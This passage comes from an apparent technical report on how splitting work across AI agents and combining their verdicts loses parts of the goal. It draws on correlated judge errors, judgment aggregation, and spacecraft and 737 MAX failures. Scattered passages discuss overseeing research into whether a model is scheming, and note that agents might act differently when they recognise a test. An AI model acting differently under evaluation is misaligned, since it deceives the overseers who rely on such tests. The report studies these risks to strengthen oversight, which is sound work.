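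Choosing more accurate judges does not prevent them from making the same mistakes. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Making a panel more independent is not always worth the loss in accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had the highest effective number of independent judges, 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models.

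In all three studies, the judges on a panel answered the same question. Verdicts on different parts of a task may share fewer errors, although verdicts on parts that rely on the same data could share more.

### Three judges, two premises and no agreed verdict

Verdicts can also combine badly even when they are plain yes-or-no answers and every judge reasons perfectly. List and Pettit (2002) illustrate this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if there was a valid contract *and* the defendant breached it.

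| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. With three premises, the rejection can even be unanimous. In another of their examples, each of the three reasons for giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure has majority support among employees, but every employee opposes giving up the rise.

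List and Pettit prove that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Their theorem concerns two or more people who judge at least two premises, the conjunction of those premises and its negation. Each person's judgements are complete (they accept each statement or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). The theorem states that no procedure can guarantee group judgements with the same three properties while meeting three conditions:

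- It works for every combination of judgements that such people could hold.
- It treats all the people alike.
- It treats all the statements alike, so that the group's answer on each depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for each.

The court example shows why. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have two supporters, so a procedure that meets the conditions must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because it means accepting that the defendant is liable, which implies that there was a valid contract.

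A premise-based procedure takes a vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, so this court would find the defendant liable. It gives up the third condition, because it treats the conclusion differently from the premises, and it can overrule what most or even all of the judges think about the conclusion. Under a conclusion-based procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains, the judges vote only on liability and the court ignores their opinions on the premises. The court then finds the defendant not liable, but it has no collective reasons for its decision.

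*Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision* shows that the premise-based procedure is clearly better than the conclusion-based one at reaching the truth for the right reasons. If the reasons don't matter, the premise-based procedure is still usually better, but the conclusion-based one is sometimes more accurate.

Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to cancel a tool. Canceling the tool is right only if no other tool relies on it and it holds no records the company must keep. Each reviewer independently judges each condition correctly 80% of the time.

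| Situation | Premise-based vote cancels | Conclusion-based vote cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true (cancelling is right) | 80% | 70% |
| One premise false | 9% | 7% |
| Both premises false | 1% | 0.5% |

The conclusion-based vote misses more good cancellations but makes fewer bad ones, which may be better when a cancellation is hard to undo.

If each reviewer sees only one part, the procedure is premise-based by default. Nobody votes on the conclusion, so nobody can notice that most reviewers would have rejected it. If a few reviewers judge both premises and the conclusion, the supervisor can see such conflicts and look into them before anyone cancels anything.

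List and Pettit also discuss requiring larger majorities. If there are *k* statements to vote on, accepting only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the voters guarantees consistency. For the court's three statements, that means more than two thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. But many questions would then remain undecided.

### A fact that disappears between levels

In practice, the person combining the verdicts often works from summaries, not from the full set of verdicts assumed so far. This is how the missing service accounts in Ritchie and colleagues' example could lead to a cancellation (the figures are invented).

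| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Executor's notes | 3 logins by people and 40,000 requests from service accounts in 12 months |
| Usage table | Logins: 3 |
| Comparison | $18,000 a year for 3 logins, so the tool is underused |
| Recommendation | Cancel |

Only the step from the notes to the usage table loses information. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against the comparison, and the comparison against the usage table, will find no mistake. Even the usage table is accurate, because its login column records three logins and there were three.

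If the same table supplies the figures for every tool, 30 separate verdicts of "underused" could share this error, because they all depend on one decision about what to count.

### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) describes an early large-scale test of this kind of recombination. The researchers trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could read only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained, usually after three more rounds.

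The split made supervision much faster. Reading a book took a person more than 12 hours and writing a summary took another hour, together over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. But people judged each summary only against the text the model had directly received, which after the first round consisted of other summaries. If an earlier summary had left something out, people could not mark down a later one for omitting it too.

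Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 15% of the best model's summaries received a 5 and over 5% received a 6, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next.

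The summaries often read like a list of events instead of a coherent account. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned the presidency. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand" for a dance, but the model, given only a short extract, described this as a marriage proposal. Small signs of growing love or resentment were a harder problem, because each may be too minor for a chapter summary even if together they are a main theme of the book. Changing where the program cut the text also changed the summaries considerably.

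Wu and colleagues thought that errors might have accumulated less if people could consult the original text, but this would have complicated the work, and their models could not read enough text at once. Today's leading models can read a whole novel at once, so a book no longer needs to be split up. The problem now arises with larger bodies of material, such as weeks of work by a team of agents. Ritchie and colleagues mention two agent designs from 2025 that address it. HiAgent replaces finished work with summaries but lets the agent retrieve the details, while ReCAP shows the agent the parent plan again after each subtask so that it can revise the plan based on what it found.

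Supervision methods that split tasks have been slower to reach everyday use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, and no known research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output.

### Mapping what the verdicts share

Bowkis and colleagues mention one remedy, a Bayesian belief network, which Bloomfield and Rushby proposed for safety cases in 2020. This is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow from each fact to those that depend on it. In the example of the ten reports, "the model is safe" and "the framework is wrong" would each have an arrow to every report. The odds of 2 to 1 came from working through this network by hand.

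The network helps only with dependence that someone has thought of. It also needs good estimates, since raising the chance of a wrong framework from 0.1% to 1% cut the odds from 98:1 to 12:1. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion compares the problem to the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how often loans would fail together. Their models worked until prices fell and many loans failed at once.

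Hossain and colleagues suggest estimating shared errors from a small set of examples with trusted answers. This is practical for a panel that grades ordinary work, but nobody has such a set for judging whether the next, more capable model is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on problems with known answers, such as research that human teams completed after the agents' training cutoff.

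A list of shared assumptions and data sources would be an easier start. A participant in the LessWrong discussion has built prototypes of an interface that displays them, to show readers when one faulty dataset would invalidate three projects. The participant has not yet found a version useful enough to adopt. For the subscription review, one line would be enough: "All 30 verdicts of 'underused' rely on the same usage table, which counts logins only."

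### Passing doubts upward

Whoever combines the results also needs to know what each executor was unsure of. Wu and colleagues told the people writing and judging summaries to mark uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]", but did not measure whether the marks reached the final summary or improved it. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, asking executors to report pages they could not open helped one model and hurt another. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), researchers still need to develop validated ways of combining uncertainty across an agent's steps.

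Passing doubts on matters most when each one seems too small to mention. If the review recommends 40 cancellations and each has a 5% chance of breaking an integration, on average two will break one. It would be fair to describe each cancellation as "very probably safe", but misleading to describe the whole list that way.

Doubts are easier to combine if every executor reports them in the same form. For the tool with three logins, the usage table could have columns for what the figure counts, what it leaves out, and what the executor could not check. An executor that has to fill in the second column is much less likely to forget 40,000 requests. The extra columns take longer to read, so the person combining the results might read them only for tools marked for cancellation.

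### Condensing the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues also propose compactification, in which an agent would periodically produce a few new research results that capture what a large body of work has found. A second agent would see only these results and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The better its predictions, the higher the score. People would then have fewer results to check and fewer connections between them to work out. Asking an agent to pick the most important existing papers would also shorten the reading, but reviewers would have to trust the agent's choice.

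The proposal is untested, and its scoring has two weaknesses. If all the original papers share a mistaken framework, the condensed results that best predict their conclusions will probably contain the same mistake. A fact that changes only one conclusion in a thousand, like the service accounts behind one tool, would add very little to the score.

Requiring at least one of the condensed results not to rely on the main framework would therefore make sense. In the example of the ten reports, one positive report from a separate, reliable method would double the odds again, as much as all ten did together.

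## Testing the assembled result against the original goal

Reviewers can verify a result by comparing it with its written specification, or validate it by comparing it with what the person who set the task wants. Only validation can reveal an error in how the task was split, because the specification comes from that split.

Suppose an executor in the subscription review is told to count the logins on each administration page. A verifier repeats the count, gets the same figures and approves the part. The head of engineering then reads the list of cancellations and asks why it includes the tool that runs the nightly backups. The head of engineering catches the mistake that the verifier missed because they are thinking about backups and have never seen the instruction about logins.

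Verification can show that every subgoal holds, but not that the split meets the completeness condition. If a subgoal is missing or an assumed fact is false, verifying the parts again will give the same result.

End-to-end testing runs the whole chain, from the first input to the final output, in conditions as close as possible to real use. It counts as validation only if someone compares the output with the original goal. If an orchestrator writes the test from its own list of subgoals, the test only verifies that the output meets those subgoals. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson studied five losses and found that most of the components involved had worked as specified but behaved disastrously together. Aerospace engineers try to prevent this with the rule "test what you fly and fly what you test." The teams in the four cases below departed from that rule, mostly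 for reasons that seemed sensible at the time.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to observe the weather on Mars and to relay signals from Mars Polar Lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built and operated the spacecraft, and JPL navigated it. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the spacecraft's loss to a file passed between the two teams.

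The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels, which built up momentum because sunlight pressed on its solar panel. It fired small thrusters to remove the momentum, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the file used pound-seconds, which are 4.45 times as large. For example, a push of 10 pound-seconds would appear in the file as 10, and the navigation software would read it as 10 newton-seconds instead of 44.5.

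Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the orbiter had a solar panel on only one side. Engineers had planned to cancel the effect by turning the spacecraft over once a day. They later dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

| Estimate of the closest approach to Mars | Altitude (km) |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, on 15 September 1999 | 226 |
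| Navigators' estimates over the following week | 150 to 170 |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | as low as 110 |
| Calculation after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 |
| Lowest altitude the orbiter could survive | 80 |

An end-to-end test would have run a thruster firing of known size through the ground software, the file and the navigation software, then compared the predicted course with the correct one. The board found no sign that anyone had run such a test. Its chairman, Arthur Stephenson, later said that an end-to-end test would have caught the error. According to Leveson, problems with the software after launch led to a rush to get it working, and testers of the changes checked only that the file could move across the file server. The board also found that the team had not recognised this ground software as critical to the mission. The navigators, who would have to use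 the file, joined shortly before launch and took no part in testing it.

A formal acceptance test compared the software's output with hand-calculated figures, but those figures contained the same error. The test missed the error for the same reason that checking the spending list against the finance workbook failed. The spacecraft also calculated its own changes of velocity in metric units and sent them to Earth. Those figures were a better standard, but the navigators did not learn about them until long after launch.

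The first section of this report counts a failure as intent loss only if it would have happened even with perfect executors. If the board is right that the specification asked for metric units and the programmers did not follow it, the units error does not qualify. Leveson also cites the journalist James Oberg, who claims that JPL never specified the units, which would make the error an omission at the hand-over. The failure to mention the cancelled daily turn was certainly an omission of that kind. Whichever account of the units error is right, an end-to-end test would have exposed the wrong course, and the teams could have worked out the cause afterwards.

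### Ariane 5 flight 501

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence of its first launch, on 4 June 1996. It was supposed to reach orbit, so its guidance equipment had to work on Ariane 5's own flight path. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) shows how that requirement was lost.

A supplier provided two identical units, one active and one backup, that measured Ariane 5's orientation and movement. Another company, the industrial architect, simulated the complete flight-control system. The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a pre-launch alignment procedure that kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped late. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the partners kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

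The procedure converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which has a fixed maximum. Horizontal velocity builds up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, and the number exceeded the maximum. The backup unit shut down, and the active one did the same 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

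Engineers had known that seven such conversions could fail. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the other three values were either physically limited or well below the maximum, and this was true on Ariane 4 for the value whose conversion failed on Ariane 5. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nothing in that document would have led a reader to question the reasoning.

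Two tests could have found the fault. The supplier could have put a unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight. It didn't, because its specification did not contain the trajectory. The architect could have connected real units to the simulation of the whole system. The project planned to do this, but in 1992 it decided to use software that imitated the units' output instead. The board accepted that the reasons were technically valid, but thought the project had taken a definite risk in assuming that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had already validated the units. A less accurate simulation with the real units would have been better. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with data from the flight, and the units failed in the same way.

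Unlike the orbiter's units error, this is clearly intent loss. The supplier delivered what the specification required, including the shutdown after any such error. A more careful supplier working only from that document would probably have delivered the same thing.

### Starliner's first flight

In December 2019 Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew. It was meant to dock with the International Space Station and return, as a rehearsal for carrying astronauts. As Burghardt (2020) explains in *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*, the capsule needed to fire its engines 31 minutes into the flight to enter orbit, but it did not because its clock was wrong. The software had copied the time from the Atlas V rocket about 11 hours before launch, but the rocket sets the correct time only during the final countdown. Controllers manually commanded the capsule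 into a stable orbit, but by then it had too little fuel to reach the station.

Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that Boeing divided its software testing, checking one segment of the mission at a time. Its joint simulations with the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. The capsule's clock went wrong before separation, but the consequences appeared only afterward. A test of the next segment that began with a correct clock would have passed too, no matter how often engineers repeated it.

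John Mulholland, who managed the programme for Boeing, said that running the joint test for some minutes longer would have revealed the problem. The team had not recognised how much depended on the clock. A run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and the engineers thought it more logical to divide it. Mulholland told reporters that the decision was "definitely not a matter of cost", according to UPI (2020). Engineers could shorten such tests without hiding this kind of error by starting each segment from the exact state in which the previous one ended, including the clock.

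The same flight had a second software error. The capsule's service module, which holds its main engines, separates before re-entry and then fires its own thrusters to move clear. It needs a different thruster map for this than the joined spacecraft uses, but the software contained only the joined spacecraft's map, so the module might have hit the capsule. Boeing had tested this software with a stand-in for the propulsion controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for engine tests, and the stand-in had the wrong map too. Engineers corrected the software during the flight. Jim Chilton, a Boeing executive, told MIT Technology Review that they would not have found the error if the clock problem had not made them look for others.

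The review that followed found 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing, according to GeekWire. It made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about tests and simulations, including an end-to-end test before every flight. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, said NASA had not overseen Boeing's software closely enough. NASA may have put more effort into overseeing SpaceX, whose way of developing software was less traditional, because it felt more comfortable with Boeing's.

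### The 737 MAX, where the supervision was split

The 737 MAX is the closest of the four cases to decomposition-based oversight, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had divided the job of judging the aircraft. The goal was an aircraft that ordinary crews could fly safely, even when something failed. Two 737 MAXs crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) activated and the aircraft went severely out of trim. MCAS was software that could lower the aircraft's nose automatically.

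Boeing first designed MCAS for certain turns at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and gave it much more power to lower the nose. The international Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing did not update some certification documents to match, including parts of the safety assessment and of the analysis of what could go wrong. AIN (2020), reporting on a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, adds that Boeing did not submit documents to the FAA about the modifications. The table shows how the information was distributed.

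| Group | Its share of the supervision | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| FAA flight-test staff | Testing how the aircraft flies | Knew about the change to MCAS |
| FAA certification engineers | Deciding whether the design meets the rules | Key engineers told the inspector general that they did not know |
| FAA board for pilot training | Deciding what pilots must learn | Not fully aware of MCAS, which was no longer in the draft operating manual |
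| Boeing staff with delegated authority | Approving much of the design on the FAA's behalf | Worked for the company that made the change, and some reportedly felt undue pressure |

Some people therefore made decisions without relevant information that others had. Courthouse News quotes the inspector general's finding that those who approved the level of pilot training "were unaware of the revision to MCAS". A reviewer's earlier decision could be right for the version of MCAS they had seen but wrong for the one in the aircraft.

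A review of the final version as one function of the whole aircraft could have revealed this. Reviewers would have asked what happens if MCAS activates by mistake, which alarms sound, and what a surprised crew will do. Boeing assumed that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately act to relieve them, but the crews in the accidents did not respond that way. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents submitted to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function, and that they were so fragmented that it was hard to tell whether the aircraft met the requirements.

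Part of the reason was the rule for changes to an approved aircraft, under which the FAA examines the changed areas and the areas they affect but is not required to analyze every interaction across the aircraft. This saves a lot of repeated work and had suited separate changes well, but it was less suited to MCAS, which connected sensors, flight controls and pilots. The FAA office that supervised Boeing was also short of experienced engineers and had delegated a high percentage of the approvals. The review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently, though the review did not object to delegation itself.

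According to HSToday, a later audit by the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limits in the process led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. Better compliance therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, likewise wrote that meeting every applicable rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

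The review is less conclusive about communication. In the covering letter, Hart asks whether poor communication explains why nobody dealt with the consequences of making MCAS more aggressive. The recommendations also come from individual members, who did not have to agree on them.

The subscription review could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a reviewer approves a rule that marks any tool with fewer than five users, expecting someone to look at each marked tool. A week later, the orchestrator decides that marked tools will go straight onto the cancellation list. The rule and its approval look the same, but the rule is now much more dangerous. Each approval should record which version of the part the reviewer saw and what the part was for. If either changes, the approval should lapse until someone reviews the part again in its current role.

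### Assumptions that go out of date

In all four cases, a team had reused something that had worked before.

| Case | What the team reused | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Software from an earlier mission, Mars Global Surveyor | Thrusters of another size, which needed a new equation |
| Ariane 5 | Measuring units from Ariane 4 | A much faster build-up of horizontal velocity |
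| Starliner | A propulsion controller design from another programme | A second thruster map for use after separation |
| 737 MAX | Data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration | A function that also had to work at low speed |

The developers' explanation of the orbiter's units error, which Leveson reports, shows how easily this happens. The old thruster equation included the factor of 4.45 but didn't label it as a conversion, and the team lost it when they replaced the equation with the manufacturer's new one. The navigators also expected the orbiter to behave much like its predecessor, so they learned too little about how it differed.

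Leveson argues that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. That seems a little too strong, since years of use on Ariane 4 had presumably removed some faults that would also have mattered on Ariane 5. But years of safe use can't test an assumption that was true the whole time.

Assumptions can also go out of date during a task. The orchestrator of the subscription review might correctly assume that no contract has a notice deadline before the review ends on 12 June. If the review takes two weeks longer, that assumption may be false, even though the contracts and instructions haven't changed. A company that reuses the same split the next year also reuses all of its assumptions.

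It would help to write next to each assumption what would make it false and who would know if that happened. For example, "No deadlines before the end of the review" depends on the end date, so whoever moves the date has to check the contracts again. The person who assembles the result should confirm that every assumption on the list still holds. The Ariane board recommended something similar when it asked the project to give the documents that justify design decisions as much attention as the code. It had found that the source code didn't directly refer to the reason for leaving three conversions unprotected, and that the volume of other documents hid the decision from outside reviewers.

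### How common are errors at interfaces?

In a 1993 study, Robyn Lutz analysed 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to Leveson's summary, the errors that threatened safety most often arose because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed to work, or because developers had misunderstood the interface between the software and the rest of the system. Errors that did not affect safety tended to have other causes.

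This is useful evidence that requirements and interfaces deserve attention, but it doesn't show how likely a particular interface is to contain an error. Estimating that would require knowing how many interfaces there were and how many errors the tests missed. The sample also begins after tests of single components had already removed some errors. The following invented example shows how much that can matter.

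| | Coding errors | Interface errors | Interface share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before component tests | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Found by component tests | 90 | 2 | |
| Left for system tests | 10 | 18 | 64% |

The share of errors that are interface errors grows from a small minority at the start to a clear majority at the end, simply because component tests are bad at finding them. Lutz's sample is therefore a poor guide to how often developers make each kind of mistake, but a better guide to what a test of the assembled result has to look for. Still, errors from two spacecraft projects decades ago may not be typical of the errors AI agents make.

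### What the four failures can't establish

These cases are well documented because they went wrong. Nobody has counted how many projects skipped an end-to-end test and succeeded. There are probably many, since Mulholland told Aerospace America that testing a mission in chunks was not unique to Boeing. The cases show how the goal can get lost between separately tested parts, but not how often this happens or how many failures end-to-end tests prevent.

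Hindsight is a problem too. Leveson warns that after an accident it is always easy to find a test that would have exposed the error, and much harder to show that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand. This objection is weakest for Ariane 5, because the project had chosen the right test and then dropped it. It has some force for Starliner because nobody suspected the clock, but a full run from launch to docking would have found the error anyway. It is stronger for the 737 MAX, because an aircraft-level review would have helped only if the reviewers had imagined a realistic failure and tested it with realistic crews.

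Other causes contributed. The group operating Mars Climate Orbiter was running three missions at once and had a single navigator for this one. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre that could have raised the orbiter's path, but had not prepared one. With more staff and better preparation, the mission might have survived the units error.

Investigations can also settle on too narrow an explanation. Ten of Starliner's thrusters failed during the 2019 flight, after the clock error caused excessive firing. On its first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, several thrusters failed again and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement near the station. In a letter reported in February 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that the investigations of the first two flights had often stopped at the immediate cause and had sometimes got even that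 wrong (NASASpaceflight, 2026). The end-to-end software tests recommended in 2020 were still a sensible response to the clock error, but a software simulation can reveal a propulsion fault only if its model of the thrusters includes that fault.

### Testing AI work that nobody can judge whole

A final review against the original instruction greatly improved the results of Zhang's smartphone agent, but in that case the screen showed whether a task was done. When the task is to go through 200 subscriptions or research whether a new AI model is scheming, supervisors have to rely on partial tests.

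| Test | How it could work in the subscription review | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known answers | Run the same split on an invented company with planted problems | Problems that nobody thought to plant |
| Later outcomes | Switch off the marked tools for two weeks before cancelling them | Harm that takes longer to appear |
| Expert review of a sample | Follow ten payments from the bank and card statements to the recommendations | Rare errors, and errors in the total |
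| Comparison with an unsplit attempt | Have one person review a single department's tools without seeing the split | Mistakes that both attempts share |

Tasks with known answers are the best way to find out which requirements a split tends to lose. Such a task could use an invented company with one tool that staff pay for by card, one that only service accounts use and one contract that renews next week. If the tool used only by service accounts is on the final list of cancellations, the split has probably lost R5, the requirement to count all use. Someone other than the orchestrator should plant the problems, or they will cover only what the orchestrator already had in mind. Agents might behave differently if they recognise the company as a test.

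A good record on such tasks is evidence about similar tasks. Using research from after the agents' training cutoff, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, would at least stop agents from remembering the answers. But the next AI model may differ from earlier ones in exactly the way that matters, as Ariane 5 differed from Ariane 4. Before relying on the record, a supervisor should list the known differences and ask which assumptions each might break.

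Judging the result by later outcomes doesn't depend on anyone's list of requirements. If the company switches off a file converter as a trial and the accounting program stops receiving invoices, someone will complain, even if nobody had thought about integrations. The trial has to be reversible and end before the notice deadline. Starliner's first flight was a trial of this kind, because it exposed the clock error with no one on board. But this method catches some errors much more easily than others. If the company keeps a tool it should have cancelled, no one will complain. The method is also unsuitable for finding out whether a model is scheming.

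The errors an expert can find by sampling depend on where the sample starts. Checking ten entries from the final list can reveal wrong prices and misjudged tools, while starting from ten payments in the bank and card statements can also reveal missing subscriptions. Following a few items through every step is also better than inspecting a different item at each step, because errors like the lost service accounts appear only when someone compares the beginning with the end. The equivalent in AI research would be to trace one claim in the final assessment back to the raw experimental results. The expert still has to check properties of the whole, such as the budget total, separately, and needs to sample more items to find rarer errors.

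An unsplit attempt is useful mainly when it disagrees with the split one, because each disagreement is worth investigating. Agreement is harder to interpret because both attempts may have missed the same requirement. Suppose each attempt has a one in five chance of missing a requirement. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time and they disagree 32% of the time. If the same model makes both attempts and always misses the same things, both miss it 20% of the time and they never disagree. An unsplit attempt by a person or another developer's model would therefore be a better comparison, although models from different developers still shared many errors in the judging panels described earlier.

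Nobody can do the largest tasks without splitting them, so the comparison has to use a smaller version, such as one department's subscriptions. This can show whether the instructions for collecting usage figures lose part of the goal, but not what happens when two departments depend on the same tool. The two-week trial could show that, as long as the company switches off all the marked tools at the same time. If it tests them one by one, two tools that can each replace the other will both seem safe to cancel.

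## Auditing a split: failure modes, signs and checks

When a split task misses its goal, an audit has to find the step where part of the goal was lost. The table lists twelve ways this can happen, in the order they would arise during the work. Each row gives a sign to look for, the easiest check and something that check would miss. The last column shows whether the evidence comes from AI systems, engineering or argument alone.

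| Failure mode | Sign | Cheapest check | What the check misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation never recorded | The person who set the task objects to something that no document mentions | Show them an imagined result and ask what is wrong with it | Wishes that the imagined result happens to satisfy | AI systems, engineering |
| Requirement dropped | No part serves a recorded requirement | Look for empty rows in the trace matrix | Requirements that a part serves badly | AI systems, engineering |
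| Requirement altered | An instruction and its source use different words | Read the two side by side | Words that two people understand differently | AI systems, engineering |
| Assumption added | An instruction contains a condition with no source | Ask where each condition came from | Assumptions that nobody wrote down | AI systems, engineering |
| Plan condition lost | The plan has an "if", "before" or "until" that no instruction repeats | Search the plan for these words | Conditions that the plan never had | Argument |
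| Requirement without an owner | Several parts share a requirement and nobody checks the total | Ask who would have to report a failure | Owners who lack the authority to act | AI systems, engineering |
| Subgoals in conflict | One executor undoes another's work | Describe a single outcome that satisfies every subgoal | Conflicts that arise only in unusual conditions | Argument |
| Criterion standing in for the goal | Scores rise, but people who don't know the criteria see no improvement | Have such a person compare a few results | Flaws that this person cannot recognise | AI systems |
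| Whole-level property unseen | Every part has passed, but nobody has looked at the total or the combination | Calculate the total from the final result | Properties that nobody has thought of | AI systems, engineering |
| Doubts or dependence lost in combining | The conclusion is more certain than the parts, or many verdicts rely on one source | List the source and the open doubts next to each verdict | Errors that the judges share for other reasons | AI systems |
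| Interface untested | Tests stop where one part hands over to the next | Follow one real item across the boundary | Faults that affect only other items | Engineering |
| Assumption out of date | Something has changed since a reviewer approved the part | Compare the approval date with a list of changes | Changes that nobody recorded | AI systems, engineering |

The rows overlap. For example, a lost plan condition is also a dropped requirement if someone recorded it as a requirement. An auditor should enter each loss under the earliest step where it appears, because repairing a later step leaves the cause in place.

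The evidence column shows only that a failure happens, and for most rows nobody knows how often. The two rows marked "argument" are based on worked examples.

### How often agents lose requirements

Auditors need to look actively for signs of failure. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, about 75% of failures produced a plausible but unusable answer and no error message.

Dropped requirements are the most directly measured failure. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator and its executors build AI applications. The paper checks whether executors received one kind of detail, such as the name of the data field that holds an uploaded file. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the detail but left it out of every instruction. One such build looked for the file under three wrong names, so it never read the contract it was supposed to review. Most of the omissions were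 in document compliance tasks like this one, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. The true rate is probably higher, because when the orchestrator passed on the detail too late, the paper counted it as the executor's failure.

*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) examines a larger sample of 1,000 requirements that coding agents failed to implement. The agents left out 32.4% of them completely, while ordinary implementation errors accounted for 34.1%. The pattern may differ for newer agents working on large existing programs. In *LoLBench* (2026), the main problem in understanding requirements was misjudging the scope of the task, followed by missed constraints and incomplete coverage. But an agent that judges the scope too narrowly also leaves out part of the task, so the two findings conflict less than they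 seem to.

Altered requirements may be more common than dropped ones. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests agents that take over a project partway through and have to work out its requirements from earlier messages. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.68 for identifying the requirements but only 0.27 for recovering their specific settings. An auditor who only checks whether each requirement is present would miss errors in the settings. Updating one requirement can also make an agent lose another. When a client asked to move a battery connector on a circuit board, Opus 5.5 recorded the existing layout, including eight mounting holes, but later in the same response left the entire mechanical layout out of its updated list.

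Agents also lose information when they combine results, even if one of them has the right answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents often received a correction or new evidence during a discussion and still did not change the final answer. Stojanovska and colleagues describe an executor that gave the correct year for the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*, 2016, and an orchestrator that rejected it because it had the year as 2022.

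### Why "is anything missing?" is a poor question

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges detect omissions in medical notes. They took accurate notes of consultations and made flawed copies, removing a fact from some and adding or changing one in others. Eight versions of a judge then compared the notes with the transcript. Guessing would rate the flawed copy below the accurate one 50% of the time. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the copy had an added or changed fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

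Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped more than rewording the question or taking votes, which helped little.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Accurate notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges with few false alarms | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List of facts, each checked separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and checks in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

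Even the best method missed most of the omissions. The eight judges ran with reasoning switched off to keep costs realistic, and they might do better with it switched on.

An earlier test, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), suggests why a list helps. It gave models a text and a copy with lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. An empty row in a trace matrix similarly gives the reader something to look at where the requirement should be.

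### How the catalogue compares with published taxonomies

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures by what goes wrong in the record of an agent team's run. Their 14 failure modes fall into three groups: poor specification or system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor verification. They applied the modes to 1,642 runs, most of which used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

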